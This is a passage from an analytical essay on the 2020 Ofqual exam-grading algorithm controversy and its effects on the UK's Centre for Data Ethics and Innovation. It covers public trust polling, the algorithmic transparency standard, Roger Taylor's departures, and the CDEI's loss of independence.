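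Taylor's account of who made the human decisions is less convincing. Sherwood, in *An A\*, in Reputation Management?*, an article for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, compared Taylor's essay with the options paper Ofqual gave ministers on 16 March 2020. Taylor wrote that Ofqual had recommended either socially distanced exams or leaving certificates that would not count as A-levels. But in the paper, Ofqual listed the certificates among eight options it had rejected. Its shortlist of three included teachers' estimates, statistically moderated to match previous years, which is roughly what happened.

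Sherwood's conclusion that Ofqual had endorsed the use of an algorithm goes a little too far. Julie Swan, another Ofqual director, told MPs that Ofqual had called fair moderation for all students "challenging, if not impossible" in its advice of 16 March. Ofqual offered ministers an option that it doubted, and nobody should have been surprised when they took it.

Taylor also pointed to a broad consensus in favour of standardising. In Ofqual's consultation, 89% of respondents had supported its aims for the model. Sherwood answered that people had agreed to something they had not seen. He had supported the idea himself at first, assuming that an algorithm would flag unusual grades for exam boards to discuss with the school. His objection is fair and makes the late publication of the model more serious, because Ofqual was relying on the agreement of people who did not know the details.

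Duong objected on ethical grounds in his comment on the Schools Week interview. He wrote that professionals asked to solve an unsolvable problem have a duty to tell the client so, and that they must also object if the solution sacrifices fairness to individuals. He asked whether Ofqual had hidden its test results from ministers as well as the public. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual had raised the issue of the model's accuracy with ministers throughout. Swan added that a paper for a ministerial group on 1 May had warned of widespread dissatisfaction, and that Ofqual had briefed Downing Street on 7 August about the risk to exceptional students.

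If that is correct, ministers share responsibility for much of what went wrong. They cancelled the exams, chose calculated grades and told Ofqual to keep the results close to those of earlier years, which made a large number of individual errors unavoidable. Ofqual decided how the model worked, how to treat small classes, when to publish the details and whether to leave anomalies to the appeals process, and it chose to go ahead. Taylor wrote in his statement to MPs that Ofqual could have rejected the direction but had judged the policy to be in students' best interests. But he told the committee that refusing because the public would never trust the results would have exceeded a regulator's proper role. That view is hard to reconcile with Ofqual's statutory objective of maintaining public confidence.

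The Office for Statistics Regulation declined to judge whether any regulator had performed well or badly. It found that they had all acted with honesty and integrity but had not fully communicated the limitations of their models. It also recommended clear roles for the person who commissions a public body's model, typically a minister, and the officials who develop it. The CDEI had raised the same accountability issue in 2019. Taylor said in his written statement that the implementation was "entirely down to Ofqual", but that the blame lay "with us collectively".

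## What happened to the CDEI's credibility and leadership

Critics also said the exam affair had damaged the CDEI's credibility. That could mean that the public came to distrust algorithms, that experts thought less of the CDEI, or that the CDEI lost its independence from ministers. It did become less independent, but probably not because of the exams.

### Public trust in algorithms

Deltapoll surveyed a representative sample of more than 2,000 UK adults for the CDEI in late July 2020, before results day, and did so again in mid-October, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making Appendix B* (2020). The share who were aware that algorithms might be supporting decisions about them rose from 57% to 62%. Deltapoll asked only these people whether they agreed that they did not mind a machine supporting a decision about them, as long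 as it was "fair and accurate". The share who disagreed rose from 19% to 23%.

In the 2020 bias review, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation concluded that this did not suggest "a step change in public attitudes". That seems fair, because both rises are small, though slightly larger than chance alone would usually produce in samples of this size. The share of all adults who knew about algorithms and objected to them rose from about 11% to about 14%.

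The poll cannot show what caused the change. Some of the new objectors may have first heard of algorithms through the exam results and disliked them from the start. But they are unlikely to account for the whole change. If everyone who already knew about algorithms in July had kept the same opinion, about seven in ten of the newly aware would have had to object to produce a change that large.

The wording of the question limits the poll more than its size does. Respondents had to assume that the decision was fair and accurate, which students disputed about their grades, so a student who was furious in August could still have agreed with the statement. The question was also about a machine that supports a decision, whereas Ofqual's model mostly made the decision itself. People seem to care a great deal about that difference. Freeguard's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm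 fiasco* cited government polling in which 80% of the public would be comfortable with artificial intelligence helping a doctor, but only 19% with it replacing one.

The poll therefore shows that most people who knew about algorithms still accepted them in principle. It does not show whether they trusted public bodies to use them well, and the questions did not mention the CDEI.

### What experts said about the CDEI

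Of the expert criticism, Freeguard's article comes closest to criticising the CDEI. The Institute for Government, a think tank, published it in the week Ofqual withdrew the grades. Freeguard quoted the foreword to the CDEI's 2019 report, which said that data-driven technology brings ethical challenges that need careful handling. He pointed out that Taylor had written the foreword and "also happens to be the chair of Ofqual".

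The remark was embarrassing for Taylor, but Freeguard did not blame the CDEI. He blamed the people who chose the model's rules and data, and a government that had been warned about the likely problems. His article mentioned the CDEI's work alongside years of warnings from technologists, ethicists and journalists.

Civil Service World's *Five data-ethics and AI experts on... what we can learn* published comments collected that week by the Open Data Institute, which promotes the open and trustworthy use of data. None of the five mentioned the CDEI or Taylor. Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute thought Ofqual had recognised the difficulty of defining fairness but had not done enough about it, and suggested that teachers could have standardised grades together. Rachel Coldicutt, an independent technologist, said Ofqual should have set up and explained the appeals process in advance. Cori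 Crider of the legal campaign group Foxglove called the affair "political, not technical", because nobody had sought the public's consent to grading by algorithm.

Swee Leng Harris of the philanthropic organisation Luminate criticised Ofqual on legal grounds, and Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the affair had done "immeasurable harm" to confidence in public bodies' use of algorithms. Kind wanted independent reviewers to assess such systems. The government already had an expert committee on data ethics, the CDEI, yet none of the five suggested giving it this job or asked why it had been absent. They may have been concentrating on Ofqual, but their silence also suggests that the CDEI had little public profile to lose.

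Later praise for the CDEI came mostly from people connected with it. In *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), a blog post marking the end of the advisory board, departing member Marion Oswald wrote that it had "forged its own respected identity". She was well placed to judge, but a farewell message on the CDEI's own blog is not strong evidence.

### The call for mandatory transparency

Another measure of the CDEI's standing is whether the government took its advice. In its 2020 bias review, the CDEI recommended that the government require all public sector organisations to publish information about any algorithm that significantly influences significant decisions about individuals. They would have to explain how they decided to use the algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the wider decision and what they had done to treat people fairly.

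Ministers had rejected a similar idea in September 2018, when the Commons Science and Technology Committee asked for a public list of algorithms with significant impacts. Freeguard urged them to reconsider.

The CDEI and the Cabinet Office developed the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The government published it in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme, and few public bodies used it at first. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 published records in May 2025, of which 53 were less than a year old, leaving about six from the first two and a half years.

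The government made the standard mandatory for its departments on 6 February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends this to non-ministerial departments, such as Ofqual, and to other central bodies that deal with the public. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that interact directly with people.

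Ofqual's 2020 model would clearly have fallen within these rules. They let an organisation withhold details that would help people game a tool, so Ofqual could probably have withheld its formula while schools were preparing their grades. But it would normally have had to publish the rest of the record and justify any omissions by the same tests that apply to a freedom of information request.

By the end of 2025, departments, excluding their attached public bodies, had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by that March, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, put the total at 125 records. It listed the 2020 exam algorithm among the controversies that show why governments need such a standard. The CDEI had nearly finished the review before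 Ofqual built its model, so this does not mean the exams prompted the CDEI's recommendation.

The duty is a government policy, not a law. Ian Murray, a technology minister, said in a parliamentary answer of 24 February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), that a team that wants money for a tool covered by the standard must first commit to publishing a record. He also acknowledged that the government has no single mandatory system for counting every AI tool in use.

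The CDEI said in 2020 that it saw no need for primary legislation on algorithmic bias, so the lack of a law is not in itself a defeat for it. The bigger shortfall is that the duty does not cover local councils and police forces, although the CDEI had studied both and wanted the whole public sector included. Some of these bodies publish records voluntarily, as Camden Council does for a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent. In September 2026 the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, still found public bodies' adoption of AI "opaque" and "unaccountable" in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*.

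People affected by algorithms have separately gained some legal rights. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that since 5 February 2026 they have been entitled to information about significant decisions based on their personal data and made by automated processing alone. They can also contest such a decision and have a human review it. These safeguards do not apply where a human was meaningfully involved.

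Ofqual had relied on a similar exception in 2020, arguing that data protection law's rule on automated decisions did not apply to the grades because people had intervened in the process. Harris replied that supplying the inputs was not enough, and neither was signing off the results if nobody ever changed them. A public body could face a similar dispute today.

### Taylor's departures and the chairs who followed

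Taylor left Ofqual first, telling Gavin Williamson on 15 December 2020 that he would step down at the end of the year, one year into a new three-year term. In the government's press release, *New interim chair of Ofqual* (2020), Taylor referred to "a very difficult summer" but did not give it as his reason for leaving. Williamson praised his commitment to high standards and did not mention the algorithm. Ian Bauckham, a board member who ran a group of academy schools, took over as interim chair.

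Taylor remained at the CDEI for another six months. Ministers evidently did not think the exam affair required removing him immediately from a body that advised them on algorithms. In May 2021, as Computer Weekly reported, the government announced that it was recruiting a new chair and a "refreshed board" after what it called two and a half years of successful operation. Taylor's term ran until the end of June.

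On 30 June, Taylor (2021) published advice for the new board in *Reflections from Roger Taylor*, a guest article for techUK. He wrote that using AI in high-stakes decisions, such as those in policing and child protection, is "never likely to build public trust and support". He did not think such uses were wrong in principle, but he wanted the government to put more effort into helping people with everyday matters, such as finding jobs and training or managing their pensions. CDEI surveys had found that only 8% of people thought the government's use of data about them brought them any direct benefit. He believed this was why public trust was "tenuous" and broke down quickly when concerns arose.

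The advice fits what had happened to the exam grades in August 2020, but Taylor did not mention them. He said that the UK had "lost ground" since 2019 in its ambition to lead the world on managing AI, and attributed this to the pandemic, Brexit, a change of government, and growing support elsewhere for new laws and regulators dedicated to AI. As the former chair of Ofqual, he might have been expected to include the exam grades in this account.

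Oliver Dowden, the Digital Secretary, thanked Taylor in a letter dated 1 July and published on 5 July. The *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021) called the CDEI "world-renowned" and described how its reviews had influenced policy. It did not mention the 2020 exams.

The Spectator's gossip columnist, Steerpike, thought it did so indirectly. *Exams farce chief out at top data body* noted that the department had released the letter quietly on a busy news day, and suggested that a passage about the need to "get some fundamental things right" and build public trust in data might have a particular meaning for Taylor. The passage reads more naturally as a general statement of policy, and it comes near the end of a long and warm letter. The column is better evidence of how the press saw the two bodies, since it called the CDEI "little-known" and described Taylor as best known for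 Ofqual.

Ministers had not found a permanent successor by 10 September 2021, when they announced a new advisory board. Edwina Dunn, the deputy chair, agreed to serve as interim chair during the search. She left in January 2023. In *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*, Dunn (2023) announced that Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, would be interim chair until September 2023.

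Lawrence was still interim chair when the board held its last meeting on 5 September 2023, according to the minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). The board closed four days later. The search for a permanent chair had therefore failed, and Taylor was the only one the CDEI ever had.

The board's closure attracted little notice until The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* (2023) reported it. "Sacks" is too strong, since the members' fixed terms had ended, but the government made no public announcement. One member, speaking anonymously, had assumed the board would continue and was told otherwise at short notice around August. Lawrence said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. The technology department, which by then housed the CDEI, said it would draw on a broader group of experts instead of a formal board.

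The CDEI's staff carried on without the board. In February 2024 the government renamed the organisation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and less than a year later it divided up the unit's work. According to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the teams working on algorithmic transparency and the public sector joined the Government Digital Service, and the team studying public attitudes moved to the department's digital inclusion staff.

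A new AI Opportunities Unit took over AI assurance, which means checking and demonstrating that AI systems work as they should. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the government joined with BCS, the professional body for computing, to start a group that promotes assurance. Much of the CDEI's work has thus continued inside government without the committee that Taylor chaired.

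### Independence from ministers

In 2018, ministers planned to put the CDEI on a statutory footing to strengthen its independence. An Act of Parliament would have set out its functions, and ministers could not then have abolished it without going back to Parliament. The plan was still open in autumn 2020, when the government consulted on the CDEI's future functions and legal status as part of its National Data Strategy consultation. At least one respondent, the think tank Policy Connect, supported the change.

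On 10 September 2021, ministers dropped the idea of making the CDEI a statutory body. In a statement from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, John Whittingdale, the minister for data, said the CDEI's status as an expert committee was "adequate" and there was no plan to change it "at this time". The CDEI would not report to Parliament separately from its department, and its main role would now be to help put the government's data and AI policy into practice.

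This was a considerable change for a body that Taylor had once told MPs could tell ministers what they should not have done. A committee that helps to carry out a policy is badly placed to criticise it. The decision also left ministers free to close the board two years later without a vote in Parliament.

The timing somewhat supports the idea that the exam row was responsible. The government published the National Data Strategy in September 2020, within weeks of the row, and made its decision a year later. After a public fight over an algorithm, ministers might not have wanted a stronger watchdog for algorithms, especially one whose chair had been so closely involved.

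The government gave different reasons. Whittingdale cited an internal review of the CDEI and the responses to the consultation, and argued that organisations needed more practical help to use data responsibly. He did not mention the exams, though ministers do not always give all their reasons. The timing also suggests that the exams were not the cause, because ministers had already let two years pass without legislating before any student received a grade from Ofqual's model.

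Taylor himself favoured the shift to practical work. His first piece of advice to the new board was "The delivery is the policy", and Dowden credited him with helping to define the CDEI's future role. If he helped to design that role, it is unlikely to have been a punishment for his conduct at Ofqual, although this does not show that he agreed with abandoning the statutory footing.

People inside the CDEI blamed its loss of independence on ministers' lack of interest. A former senior official told The Record that staff had originally assumed the CDEI would leave government control, but that by the time it was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". Downing Street had also turned its attention to a new taskforce on the most advanced AI systems. Former insiders have a motive to blame ministers, but they would also have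 had good reason to mention the exam affair if they thought it had ruined the CDEI's chances, and they did not mention it in that account.
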